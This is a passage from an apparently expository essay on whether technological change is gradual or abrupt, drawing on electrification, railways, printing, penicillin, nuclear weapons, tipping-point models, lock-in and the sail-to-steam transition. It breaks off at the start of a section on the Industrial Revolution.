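Park and Magee look for discontinuities in knowledge rather than performance, using the citations between patents. Their best measure identifies patents that bring together separate lines of work and whose content persists in many later patents. In simulated patent networks that each contained one artificial breakthrough, the measure ranked the breakthrough among the top three patents at least 96% of the time. They also tried it on magnetic data storage, where it gave high ranks to three patents for the giant magneto-resistance spin valve, a new kind of sensor that historians of the field already regarded as a breakthrough.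 Three patents in one field make a small test. But if storage performance also kept to its exponential trend, as Magee's group found for technologies in general, engineers changed the principle on which the devices worked without altering that trend.

The smooth curves are compatible with the jumps in the records because the two measure different things. Magee's group studies "technological domains", each made up of devices that serve one function using one recognisable body of knowledge. On that definition, liners and aircraft belong to different domains, as do TNT and the atomic bomb. Each domain can improve exponentially for as long as people work on it. When the record for crossing an ocean or destroying a target passes from one domain to another, it may improve by a small step or by a factor of thousands.

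## Do jumps in performance become jumps in society?

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, put the speed record 351 years ahead of its trend, but it changed hardly anyone's journey. The aircraft carried two men and crash-landed in an Irish bog. Regular transatlantic passenger service by aeroplane began in 1939, and ships carried more people across than aircraft did until the late 1950s, nearly forty years after the record flight.

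### From invention to use

Part of such a delay is further engineering, and part is the time users take to change over. Owners rarely replace a machine as soon as a better one appears, because they have already paid for the old one. Suppose a mill's output costs £4 a unit in machinery and £6 in running costs, and a new machine appears that costs £7 a unit in all. Anyone equipping a new mill will buy the new machine, but owners of old machines will keep them, since the £4 is already spent and £6 is less than £7. If machines last thirty years and their ages are evenly spread, about a thirtieth of the old ones wear out each year, so even a sudden invention takes thirty years to spread through the whole trade. If the new machine costs only £5 a unit in all, owners do best to scrap their old machines as soon as they can get the new one. How fast a better machine spreads therefore depends on how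 its total cost compares with the running costs of the old one, not on how far it is ahead of the trend.

Most major technologies also need other investments, such as power stations for motors or runways for aircraft, and investors and users may each wait for the other to commit first. People then have to reorganise their work, largely by trial and error. New rules tend to come late because legislators seldom know what to regulate until something has gone wrong. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) writes that a general-purpose technology requires, among other things, new facilities, skills, forms of organisation, kinds of legal property, regulations and habits of mind. He thinks these typically take decades to put in place.

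The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured part of the delay in 2010, using data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over about two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and the lag was shorter for newer technologies. This lag doesn't include the time a technology then takes to spread among the country's users, which may be decades. But the average includes many poor countries, and the lag is usually much shorter in the country that invented the technology.

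### Factories before and after the electric motor

Electricity changed American factories long after it first reached them. Edison introduced central generating stations in 1881, and a factory probably first used an electric motor to drive machinery in 1883. Electric motors then supplied a growing share of factories' mechanical power, as shown below, according to David and to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999).

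| Year | Electric share of mechanical power in US factories |
|---|---|
| End of the 1880s | Under 0.5% |
| 1899 | About 5% |
| 1904 | 11% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% |

Early electric motors did little for productivity because factories used them in place of steam engines and changed nothing else. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the older system, in which a steam engine or water wheel turned iron shafts that ran the length of the ceiling on every floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. All the shafts and belts ran all day, even when few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop work in a whole room. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the work called for a different order. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, the new electric motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced,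 and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the same kind of shafts and belts.

Engineers next divided the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. "Unit drive", in which each machine has its own motor, became common only later. It removed the overhead shafts, so factories could be lighter, single-story buildings with the machines arranged in the order of the work. Managers could also alter one department without stopping the others.

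David and Wright attribute the slow adoption largely to old plants that were still serviceable. Replacing a working factory built around shafts was unprofitable, even if nobody building a new one would have chosen that design. Electricity was also expensive until about 1914–17, when regional utilities cut their prices substantially in real terms. They could do this partly because new political arrangements had largely freed them from regulation by individual towns, which made it easier to build large networks.

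Productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. David and Wright call this a "remarkable discontinuity". Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing, not just in a few exceptional industries.

The adoption figures show no such break. Electricity's share of factory power rose by about 2.7 percentage points a year between 1904 and 1919 and by about 2.8 in the 1920s. But factories changed how they used their motors. David found that the surge in productivity was strongly associated with the spread of small motors that drove individual machines, and much less with the replacement of steam. So the social effect was late but not gradual, and a forecaster who looked only at electricity's share of factory power would have missed it.

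Higher wages also contributed to the surge. The war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the 1920s the hourly wage of industrial workers was 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became more selective and tried harder to keep experienced workers. David and Wright think that electrification and these changes in employment reinforced each other, because an electrified plant was easy to disrupt and needed reliable workers. They also stress that the 1920s were a good time to invest in new buildings. It is hard to separate the effect of electric motors from the effects of higher wages and new factories.

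The surge was also partly temporary. In the figures that Devine reprints, output per hour in manufacturing grew by about 1.3% a year from 1889 to 1919, 5.6% a year in the 1920s, and 2.1% a year from 1929 to 1953. The lasting increase in the growth rate was therefore much smaller than the jump in the 1920s.

### The productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Paul David (1990) replied that people might well have said the same of electric generators in 1900, when electric light had reached only 3% of American homes. He later estimated that by the late 1980s computers had spread about as far through the American economy as electricity had through American factories around 1900.

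Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that some of the delay is a measurement error. Economists calculate productivity growth by subtracting the growth of capital and labour, each weighted by its share of income, from output growth. This works badly when a firm puts effort into things that nobody counts, such as retraining staff and redesigning procedures.

Suppose that 100 workers make 100 units a year, and the firm moves ten of them to redesigning production. Output falls to 90 with the same number of workers, so measured productivity falls by 10%, although the ten have produced a valuable new design. The next year, all 100 work in production and use the design to make 110 units, so measured productivity rises by 22%. That exaggerates the improvement, because the statistics include the extra output but not the design that helped to produce it. Plotted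 over time, the error in measured productivity first dips and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J. It disappears in the long run, once investment and the stock of uncounted assets settle into a steady pattern.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used stock prices to estimate these hidden assets. If investors value a firm at more than its buildings and machines would cost to replace, and the difference is larger for firms with more computers, the researchers infer that uncounted investments came with the computers. After this adjustment, the level of American productivity was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004. The version published in 2021 put the difference at 15.9% by the end of 2017, with most of the effect coming from software. The method depends on investors being roughly right. A stock price can also be high because a firm has little competition or because investors are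 too optimistic, and either would make the hidden assets look larger than they are.

If the J-curve applied to electrification, official figures understated progress before 1919 and overstated it afterwards, so the real change was less abrupt than the measured change. But manufacturing output per hour rose by 72% in the 1920s, and uncounted redesign work could account for most of that rise only if there had been an enormous amount of it.

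### How much depended on the railways?

Historians once assumed that railways were indispensable to American growth. In 1964 the economic historian Robert Fogel tested this by calculating their "social saving", the extra cost of doing without them in 1890. He estimated that moving goods by wagon and water instead would have cost an extra 2.7% of national output. He considered this an upper limit because people without railways would have found ways to ship less. If he was right, no single invention, not even the railway, was the main source of the country's growth.

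The estimate is small because shipping by boat was cheap. *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments* (Hornbeck 2025) gives Fogel's rates for carrying a ton one mile as 0.63 cents by rail, 0.49 cents by river and 23.1 cents by wagon, plus 50 cents to move a ton from one kind of transport to another. Suppose a farm is ten miles from a river and its market is 300 miles downstream. Sending a ton there costs $4.28 by wagon and boat, against $1.89 by a 300-mile railway that passes the farm. If the farm is 100 miles from the river, the wagon and boat cost $25.07. Railways mattered most where there was no navigable water nearby, and much of Fogel's total is the lost value of land that he assumed farmers would abandon without railways.

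Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, studied the same question by measuring each county's "market access", which is roughly the number of people in all other counties, with each county counting for less the more it costs to trade with it. A new line can affect the market access of a county hundreds of miles away. They estimated how farmland values had responded to changes in market access, then calculated the effect of removing every railway in 1890. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that this would have reduced the total value of farmland by 64%, and that extra canals would have made up only 13% of the loss. Yet the annual loss to the economy was only 3.2% of output, close to Fogel's figure, because income from farmland was a small part of total income.

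Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) reached a much larger estimate in *Growth Off the Rails* by dropping the assumption, made by Fogel and by Donaldson and Hornbeck, that businesses already used labour, capital and materials efficiently. Under that assumption, an extra dollar spent on these inputs produces about a dollar's worth of goods, and society loses little when a factory closes for lack of a railway, because its workers and materials are worth about as much elsewhere. But in the manufacturing censuses, spending on inputs averaged only about 80% of revenue. Hornbeck and Rotemberg take this as evidence that factories were too small, perhaps because they could not borrow enough or kept their prices high. In that case, anything that leads factories to expand adds more to output than to costs.

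Railways led manufacturers to expand. Hornbeck and Rotemberg found that counties whose market access grew by one standard deviation more between 1860 and 1880 had 20% more growth in manufacturing productivity, mostly because they produced more and very little because their methods improved. With the population held constant, losing these gains in 1890 would have reduced output by 5.5%. Adding the 2.7% loss that Fogel estimated from higher transport costs gives 8.2%, about three times his estimate.

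The 27% figure, which attracts the most attention, comes from a scenario in which fewer people would have immigrated to the United States without railways. Workers' well-being is the same with and without railways in this scenario, so the loss reflects a smaller American economy, not poorer workers. The difference between 8.2% and 27% therefore depends mainly on immigration. The difference between 2.7% and 8.2% depends on whether businesses used their inputs efficiently, and the answer depends heavily on census data. If the census missed some of the factories' costs, the factories were less profitable than they appear, and the benefit of expanding them was smaller.

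All these estimates compare the economy of 1890, after decades of railway building, with an imagined one without railways. They measure how much the country had come to depend on railways, but not how quickly this happened. They also show that a modest saving in transport can have much larger effects once other businesses respond to it, which is a reason not to judge a technology's social importance by its direct benefit alone.

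### Printing and its users

Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable metal type in Mainz by about 1450. AI Impacts dates the press to 1492, when printers were already working in many European towns. The mistake probably makes little difference to its results, because its data points for book production are so far apart that the first one after 1450 is also the first one after 1492.

In that series, the doubling time of Western European book production fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after the printing press appeared. This is a break in trend, with annual growth rising from about 0.7% to 1.6%. Over a century, production would grow about fivefold at the new rate, compared with twofold at the old one. Book prices fell steeply after the invention, but AI Impacts found the earlier prices too ambiguous to say whether this was a jump.

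Economists had found no effect of the printing press on national income or productivity. In 2011, Jeremiah Dittmar compared cities instead, and found that those where printers had set up presses in the fifteenth century grew 60% faster between 1500 and 1600 than otherwise similar cities. Printers may have chosen cities that were already likely to do well, so Dittmar also estimated the effect using each city's distance from Mainz, where the printing trade began. Cities closer to Mainz tended to get presses earlier, and he argued that distance from Mainz affected growth in no other way. If he is right, the press had a large effect on the cities that adopted it, but the growth accumulated over a century.

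In 1979 the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that the press itself changed intellectual life, because it produced many near-identical copies of a text. Astronomers in different cities could check the same table and send in corrections, whereas scribes had tended to add errors with each new copy. In 1998 Adrian Johns replied that early printed books were much less reliable than this. Copies of the same edition differed, and rival printers issued pirated versions. Readers came to trust print only because printers, booksellers and scholars spent generations establishing practices that made it trustworthy.

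The two accounts imply different timetables. If the press itself made texts reliable, the change should have followed soon after the first presses, wherever they went. If people had to make print reliable, the change should have come later and depended on local institutions. China had movable type in the eleventh century without a comparable upheaval, which favours Johns somewhat, although type is much less convenient for a script with thousands of characters. Dittmar's evidence doesn't settle the dispute, because a city with a press also had printers, paper merchants and educated customers, and his comparison measures the effect of all of these together.

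### Penicillin

Penicillin's benefits did not appear as a jump in the statistics, even for the people it helped most. Doctors first used it against syphilis in 1943, yet AI Impacts found no jump in American deaths from the disease between 1916 and 2015. The number of cases fell steeply after 1941, but also without a jump.

One reason is that syphilis can kill decades after infection. Even a drug that cured every new case would prevent many deaths only years later, and it could not repair existing damage. Another is that doctors could already treat syphilis before penicillin. They had used arsenic-based drugs since 1910, and the government had expanded testing and treatment in the late 1930s. AI Impacts also found no clear large jump with penicillin in how well treatments worked or in their total cost, though it did not investigate either thoroughly.

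The difference was obvious to patients, though, because a course of penicillin lasted days, while the older treatment could require more than a year of injections with a toxic drug.

### What an average can hide

Change can look gradual in national figures even if it is abrupt in every town. If a thousand towns each changed completely within a single year, but those years were spread over three decades, the national average would rise gradually. An economist forecasting tax revenue can use that average, but someone who owns a stable or works at a hand loom needs to know when the change will reach their own town.

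Sometimes a whole trade disappears at once. The Pony Express, which carried letters by relays of riders between Missouri and California, announced its closure in October 1861, two days after the transcontinental telegraph line was completed. The service was expensive to run and couldn't compete with messages that arrived almost immediately. Customers could switch to the telegraph by going to another office, and nobody had to rebuild a factory around it. But for American communications as a whole, the new line was one step in an expansion of the telegraph that had been under way since the 1840s.

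Nuclear weapons are harder to fit into a gradual account, because they affected relations between the most powerful states without first having to spread through society. The only customer was one government, which already had a bomber that could carry the weapon and did not need its citizens to learn anything. A weapon can also influence other states without being used, as soon as they know what it can do.

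Nuclear weapons changed relations between states as well as the destructive power of a bomb. In both world wars, the side with more factories and soldiers wore down its opponent. Once two states can each destroy the other even after a surprise attack, that advantage no longer brings victory. Strategists then have to ask how many weapons would survive a first strike, which they did not have to consider before. The political scientist Robert Jervis called this change the nuclear revolution, and it meets the definition of a regime change.

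Gradualists can reply that mutual vulnerability to nuclear attack did not begin in 1945. It took about fifteen years to develop and required its own complementary investments. The United States had few bombs at first and was the only country with any until the Soviet test of August 1949. Its monopoly did not deter the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948. The first missile able to cross the Atlantic flew in 1957, and in 1960 the United States began patrols by submarines that carried nuclear missiles and were hard for an enemy to find and destroy. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line for emergencies only in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled.

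John Mueller, another political scientist, doubts that the bomb was decisive. He argues that the superpowers would have avoided a third world war anyway, because they remembered the second and were both fairly content with their position. This is difficult to refute, since nobody can rerun the Cold War without nuclear weapons. But it challenges only the claim that the bomb kept the peace. The change in military planning is much better documented, because both governments reorganised their forces around deterrence. Even if we date that change to 1960, it took less than half as long as American factories took to get half of their power from electricity after their first electric motor.

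## How can gradual causes produce sudden social change?

A gradual cause can have a sudden effect when a change feeds back on itself. Suppose ten shops in a town start accepting a new payment card. Each shop that accepts it makes the card more useful to customers, and each customer who carries it gives other shops a reason to accept it. If each new shop brings in half of another on average, the ten shops lead to five more, those five to two or three more, and the total approaches twenty. If each brings in nine tenths of another, the total approaches a hundred. Once the average passes one, growth continues until something else stops it, such as a shortage of shops. *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) calls this average the loop gain. A small rise in it, from 0.9 to 1.1, is enough to spread the card from a limited number of shops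 to the whole town.

### A threshold in one equation

The simplest model of a threshold is the equation

dx/dt = r + x − x³

Here *x* is the state of the system, dx/dt is how fast it changes, and *r* is an outside cause. For the payment card, *x* could describe how widely people use it, with negative numbers meaning little use, and *r* could be its advantage over cash. The term *x* is the feedback, which pushes the state further from zero. The term −x³ pulls the state back toward zero, weakly when it is close and very strongly when it is far away. *Complex networks of interacting stochastic tipping elements* (2021) uses this equation for natural systems that can jump between two states.

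When *r* is 0, the system can rest at −1 or at 1. It could also balance at 0, but the slightest push would send it away. Suppose it starts at −1 and *r* rises slowly.

| Outside cause, *r* | Where the system rests, *x* |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 |
| 0.20 | −0.88 |
| 0.30 | −0.79 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 |
| Just above 0.385 | 1.15 |

Raising *r* from 0 to 0.38 moves *x* by 0.37, but raising it by less than 0.01 more moves *x* by about 1.8. As *r* grows, the lower resting point and the unstable balance point approach each other. They meet when *r* is √(4/27), or about 0.385, and then disappear, leaving the distant upper state as the system's only resting point.

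Reducing *r* back to 0.38 does not reverse the change, because the upper state still exists there. The system returns to the lower state only when *r* falls to about −0.385. Because of this hysteresis, the system's state between the two thresholds depends on its history as well as on *r*. If nobody can push *r* as low as −0.385, the change is permanent in practice.

The jump may come some time after *r* passes the threshold, because the state takes time to move. *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points* (2024) shows that the faster the cause is changing, the further past the threshold it gets before the jump. If the cause goes back across the threshold soon enough, there may be no jump. Under the rule in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds* (2017), halving the time above the threshold allows an overshoot about four times as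 large. In some systems, a fast enough change can itself cause a jump. *Tipping points in open systems* (2011) includes models that can keep up with a slow change in their surroundings but not with a fast one, even though they have a stable state at every point along the way.

A jump in one system can also trigger a jump in another, as *Coupled catastrophes* (2014) describes. Suppose the second system's *r* includes a tenth of the first system's state and is initially 0.25. When the first system jumps from −0.58 to 1.15, the second's *r* rises by about 0.17, to 0.42. The second system was well below its threshold, but this rise takes it past, so it jumps too.

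Scientists use the equation because it approximates how many systems behave near a threshold. They did not derive it from any particular society, so anyone who applies it to people has to explain what *x* and *r* are and why the feedback is strong enough to cause sudden change.

### Granovetter's crowd

In a better-known model, from Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window unprompted, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, the two of them bring in the third, and eventually all 100 riot.

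If somebody with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person breaks a window, nobody is willing to be the second, and the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the original case and a demented troublemaker among solid citizens in the altered one.

Evenly spaced thresholds are a contrived case, so he also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If they all lie close to 25, hardly anyone riots. As the spread widens, the number of rioters rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. As in the equation above, a low resting point meets an unstable one and both disappear, leaving only a high one.

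A pollster who knew the exact average threshold therefore could not predict the outcome. Even knowing the full distribution of thresholds in a city may not be enough. If residents' thresholds are evenly spread and crowds of 100 form at random, Granovetter calculated a 37% chance that a crowd contains nobody with a threshold of 0, and a further 14% chance that it contains exactly one such person and nobody with a threshold of 1. At most one person therefore riots in over half of cases. Two cities with identical populations could have very different histories because of who happened to be out that evening.

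Some crowds are still predictable. When the standard deviation of Granovetter's bell curve is 5 or 20, a small change in the crowd has little effect on the result. Prediction fails near the critical value, so a forecaster needs to know how far away that value is, which can't be worked out from averages.

Granovetter meant the model to cover innovations as well as riots. He suggested it might explain why the same family-planning programme had different results in areas where people's average preferences were nearly identical. But in the basic model, everyone sees everyone else and gives each person equal weight. When he and his co-workers simulated crowds in which friends counted for more than strangers, the most common result was a single rioter, with the same evenly spaced thresholds that had produced 100 rioters in the basic model.

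### An experiment with committed minorities

Outside a laboratory, researchers can rarely vary the size of a minority and hold everything else fixed. Earlier estimates of how large a minority must be to overturn a social convention ranged from 10% of the population, in computer simulations, to about 40%, in observational studies of gender conventions. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how large the minority must be with 194 people recruited online and divided into ten groups of 20 to 30.

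In each round, the researchers paired group members at random, and both members of a pair typed a name for the same pictured face. Participants earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. They saw only their own and their partners' choices and did not know the group's size. Every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then brought in confederates, who kept using a different name whatever anyone else did.

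The confederates failed in all five groups where they made up less than 25% of the total. The largest of these minorities was 21%, and by the last round an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name. The confederates succeeded in the other five groups, where they made up at least 25%. Minorities of 25 to 27% won over between 72% and 100% of the other members, and a minority of 31% won over all of them.

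In one pair of groups, the confederates failed in one and succeeded in the other, which had one more confederate. With only one group of each kind, luck in who met whom may account for part of the difference, so the pair is not clear evidence for Granovetter's point that one missing person can stop a change from spreading.

The results fit a simple model in which people choose whichever name would have worked best in their last dozen or so encounters. In this model, the critical minority for large groups is about 24.3%, and lower if people have shorter memories. Centola and colleagues stress that they do not expect 25% to hold for conventions in general. Their subjects had no attachment to the old name and risked only a few failed rounds by switching, whereas people who change their technology often have to buy equipment and learn new skills. The experiment is good evidence that a threshold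 can exist among real people, but weak evidence about where it lies in other cases. It also did not test for hysteresis, which would have required withdrawing the confederates to see whether the old name came back.

### Increasing returns and lock-in

Many technologies become more attractive as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns. Sharpe and Day (2025) give several reasons for this in *Complexity as a Catalyst*: makers learn by doing, production on a larger scale costs less per unit, and some products are more useful when other people have them too.

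In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how increasing returns can turn small accidents into lasting outcomes. Suppose two incompatible machines, A and B, come on the market together, and buyers arrive one at a time in random order. Half of them think A is worth £10 more than B, the other half think the opposite, and each earlier sale of a machine makes it worth £1 more to the next buyer. At first all buyers follow their own taste, so A's lead rises or falls by one at random with each sale. But if A ever gets 11 sales ahead, even people who prefer B will buy A, and nobody buys B again. The same happens in reverse if B gets 11 ahead. Each machine is equally likely to win, and it takes 121 sales on average for one of them to reach that lead.

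At that point A might have 66 owners and B 55. A's share of new sales has gone from about half to 100%, but its share of machines in use is only 55%, and reaches 77% after another 121 sales. The change is therefore abrupt when measured by sales but gradual when measured by machines in use.

Reversing the outcome also gets more expensive, which is one way a trivial early difference can become practically irreversible. Just after A pulls ahead, a subsidy of a little over £1 would persuade someone who prefers B to buy B. After 1,000 more sales of A, the subsidy would have to be a little over £1,001.

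In 1985, the economic historian Paul David used the QWERTY keyboard as an example of lock-in. Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists already knew the layout, which gave new typists a reason to learn it. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected in 1990 that nobody had shown that the main rival, August Dvorak's layout of 1936, was much better. Some of the favourable tests had involved Dvorak himself, and an American government study of 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists. Their criticism is more about how much harm lock-in did than about whether it happened.

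Increasing returns do not always produce a threshold. Sharpe and Day attribute the spread of electric cars to such feedbacks, and report that electric cars' share of world car sales rose from 2.6% in 2019 to over 20% in 2024. The odds that a new car was electric rose about ninefold in those five years. Constant growth in the odds of about 56% a year, which follows a logistic curve, would produce the same rise without a tipping point.

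### From sail to steam

Buyers in Arthur's model choose between two new machines, but a new technology usually has to displace an old one that already has suppliers, skills and laws built around it. The transitions researcher Frank Geels proposed in 2002 that such changes involve three levels: niches, where new technologies improve; the established socio-technical system, which he calls the "regime"; and a surrounding "landscape" of pressures that no firm controls, such as wars, migration and economic crises. A transition happens when these pressures weaken the regime at a time when a niche technology is ready to replace it.

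Geels's main example was the change from sailing ships to steamships. Early steamships needed so much coal for a long voyage that they had little room for cargo. Owners first used them on rivers and as harbour tugs, where coal was nearby and the wind was often a nuisance. From the late 1830s the British government paid steamship companies to carry mail across the Atlantic, because it wanted a regular schedule more than a low price. Mass emigration from Europe then created a large market for passenger ships.

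Shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and paddle wheels with propellers. In the 1860s they began to fit compound engines, which used the same steam twice and needed much less coal. The Suez Canal opened in 1869 and shortened the voyage to Asia for steamers, but the winds in the Red Sea made it of little use to sailing ships. Steam tonnage on the British register overtook sail only in the early 1880s, some seventy years after the first commercial steamboats. Sailing ships still carried cargoes such as Chilean nitrate into the twentieth century.

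Each reduction in coal use made steam competitive with sail over longer distances, so shipowners switched to steam on short routes first. The trade on a route could switch quickly once steam became competitive there, while the fleet as a whole changed slowly.

In 2007, Geels and Johan Schot described several paths that change can take. The path depends largely on how strong the outside pressure is and whether an alternative is ready when that pressure comes.

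| Path | What happens | Historical case |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | There is little outside pressure, and the established system improves along familiar lines | |
| Transformation | There is some pressure but no alternative is ready, so established organisations change direction themselves | Cesspools to sewers |
| De-alignment and re-alignment | Sudden pressure breaks up the old system, and several immature alternatives compete until one wins | Horse-drawn carriages to cars |
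| Technological substitution | Strong pressure comes when an alternative is already well developed | Sailing ships to steamships |
| Reconfiguration | Firms adopt new components to solve particular problems, and the components later lead them to rearrange the whole | Traditional factories to mass production |

Substitution is the path most likely to surprise people in the established trade, because the alternative has mostly developed elsewhere. Reconfiguration resembles what happened with electric motors in factories, which first replaced steam engines and eventually led to changes in factory layout.

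The scheme is better at sorting past transitions than at predicting new ones. Audley Genus and Anne-Marie Coles pointed out in 2008 that its supporters had relied mostly on historical cases, and that the analyst decides when a transition begins and ends. The bicycle, for example, could be treated as its own transition or as a step between the horse and the car. Case studies put the length of a transition at 40 to 90 years, but those figures depend on the start and end dates the analyst chooses.

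### Old technology in a new place

The contrast between slow preparation and quick displacement also appears in evolutionary biology. In 1972 the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould argued that most species in the fossil record change little for millions of years, and that new ones appear in comparatively brief episodes, usually in small populations separated from the rest. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium. These episodes may still last tens of thousands of years, so the change from one generation to the next can be ordinary.

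Social scientists borrowed the idea of punctuated equilibrium from biology to describe firms, small work groups and government. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in 1993 that a policy tends to stay much the same for years, because vested interests and institutional habits protect it, and then changes sharply when an election or a shift in public opinion weakens that protection. But Michael Givel found in 2006 that American states' tobacco policy did not follow this pattern between 1990 and 2003, despite a large campaign for change. Some researchers also complain that social scientists adopted the idea of long stability and sudden change but left out the separate populations that, in biology, help to explain where new forms come from.

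Levinthal (1998), in *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change*, returned to the biological idea that new species form in separate populations. He argued that the critical event is usually the application of a technology to a new use, rather than a transformation of the technology itself. The new users want different things from it and may have more money to spend, so it begins to develop in a new direction. Later it may spread to other uses, including some that only an older technology had served.

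His example was wireless communication. In the late 1880s Heinrich Hertz built a transmitter and receiver to test a theory of electromagnetic waves, which only required a signal to cross a laboratory. In the 1890s Guglielmo Marconi used similar apparatus to send messages. Navies and shipowners would pay for this because no cable can reach a moving ship, and they wanted longer range, so engineers worked to increase it. Broadcasting began around 1920 with equipment that engineers had developed for messages between two parties. Anybody could listen in, which had been a defect for private messages but was what broadcasters needed.

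Each of these moves could look like a revolution to someone who used the older technology, even if the engineers had made only small changes that year. Levinthal's argument also fits the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, which followed sixteen years of improvements to aeroplanes on shorter flights. It doesn't fit the atomic bomb, which depended on a technical leap and went to an existing customer for an existing purpose. Where the argument applies, a forecaster should compare a technology's current performance with what new users would need from it, and not simply wait for an invention.

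### Can anyone identify a tipping point in advance?

Researchers apply the term "tipping point" to so many kinds of change that some of their colleagues want it used much less. Milkoreit, Hodbod and colleagues (2018), in *Defining tipping points for social-ecological systems scholarship*, warned that its various uses could hide real differences. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, note that writers have applied it to ocean currents, social cohesion, the price of clean energy and food waste. They doubt that such a broad concept can give much insight into any of these subjects.

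Their more serious objection is that large social changes that look abrupt often have roots going back decades, so a writer who credits the last event before the change neglects most of its causes. And no one can tell at the time whether the change is irreversible, because people may keep fighting over it.

Kopp and colleagues add that scholars dispute even the original example, racial segregation in American cities. Morton Grodzins and Thomas Schelling had suggested that white residents would leave a neighbourhood rapidly once the share of non-white residents passed some threshold. In 2008, David Card, Alexandre Mas and Jesse Rothstein reported finding such thresholds in most large cities, typically at a minority share of between 5% and 20%. A year later, William Easterly found that white residents had left mostly white neighbourhoods faster than mixed ones, contrary to the theory. If economists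 with decades of census data cannot agree on whether neighbourhoods tipped in the past, predicting that a society is about to tip will be even harder.

The broader evidence is no better. *Social tipping points and adaptation limits*, a paper on responses to climate change, describes most discussion of social tipping points in its field as conceptual or anecdotal. Models are more common, and Bauch and Anand reviewed a large number of them in 2024. They found many social processes that can cause tipping, but the effects depend on the type of system and its starting state.

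In response to the charge that the term "tipping point" is overused, Abrams and colleagues define it more strictly. They require a feedback strong enough to sustain itself, a threshold at which a small change in conditions has a large effect, and persistence, which makes the new state hard to reverse. A change without all three may be important, but they don't count it as a tipping point. They add that thresholds are hard to locate because most systems depend on several conditions at once, so the critical value of one shifts whenever another changes. For electric cars, the critical price would presumably depend on the number of charging stations and the cost of petrol.

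The definition helps critics challenge careless labelling because it gives them something to check. When Germany ended its purchase subsidy for electric cars at short notice in December 2023, sales of battery cars fell by more than a quarter the following year. That counts against the view that the German market had already become self-sustaining, though some buyers had probably hurried to buy before the subsidy ended, and sales recovered in 2025. But this test is possible only after a support has been removed.

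Slower recovery from small shocks may be a sign that a system is approaching a threshold. In the equation at the start of this section, the system returns to its resting point after a small shock at a rate of 3x² − 1. This rate is 2 when *r* is 0 and about 0.19 when *r* is 0.38, so recovery takes roughly ten times as long near the threshold. An observer could measure this slowing without knowing where the threshold was. In society, however, this would require a long record of similar small shocks, and few such records exist for the changes that people most want to predict. Abrams and colleagues' priorities for future research include early-warning indicators that work across different kinds of system. Granovetter's crowd would give no warning of this sort, because there is nothing to measure until somebody breaks a window.

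## Was the Industrial Revolution a break or a slow acceleration?

Britain's industrial revolution, which historians usually date from about 1760 to 1830 or 1850, is the standard example of a technological transformation. Economists have measured it more thoroughly than any other, but they still disagree about how sudden it was.

### From take-off to slow growth

For much of the twentieth century, historians described the Industrial Revolution as a rapid change. In 1948 T. S. Ashton quoted a schoolboy who had written that about 1760 "a wave of gadgets swept over England". In 1960 the economist Walt Rostow argued that an economy "takes off" when investment rises from about 5% of national income to more than 10% within two or three decades, and he dated Britain's take-off to between 1783 and 1802. The best statistics of the time, by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, seemed to support him, showing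 growth rising from under 1% a year to 3.4% in the 1780s.

In 1982 C. Knick Harley recalculated industrial output and found that it had grown about a third more slowly than earlier estimates had suggested. Much of the difference came from the weight given to each industry. An earlier index, by Walther Hoffmann, had assumed that industries without records grew as fast as the average of those with records, which in effect doubled the weights of cotton and iron from 6% to 12% each. This raised the growth rate because cotton output grew 23-fold between 1770 and 1815, while most other industries grew by between 40% and 200%. If one industry grows by 8% a year and all the others by 1%, total output grows by 1.4% a year when the fast industry has a weight of 6%, and by 1.8% when it has a weight of 12%.

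Nicholas Crafts revised national income estimates in the same direction in 1985, and he and Harley published joint estimates in 1992. They estimated that total output grew by 0.6% a year before 1780, 1.4% from 1780 to 1800, and 1.9% from 1800 to 1830, with much of the increase reflecting a growing population. Later annual estimates in *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle 1700-1850* broadly agree with theirs. Slower growth also implies that Britain was already fairly rich in 1760, because historians had a reasonable idea of nineteenth-century incomes, and working back from them at a lower growth rate gives a higher starting point.

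### What the sector accounts left over

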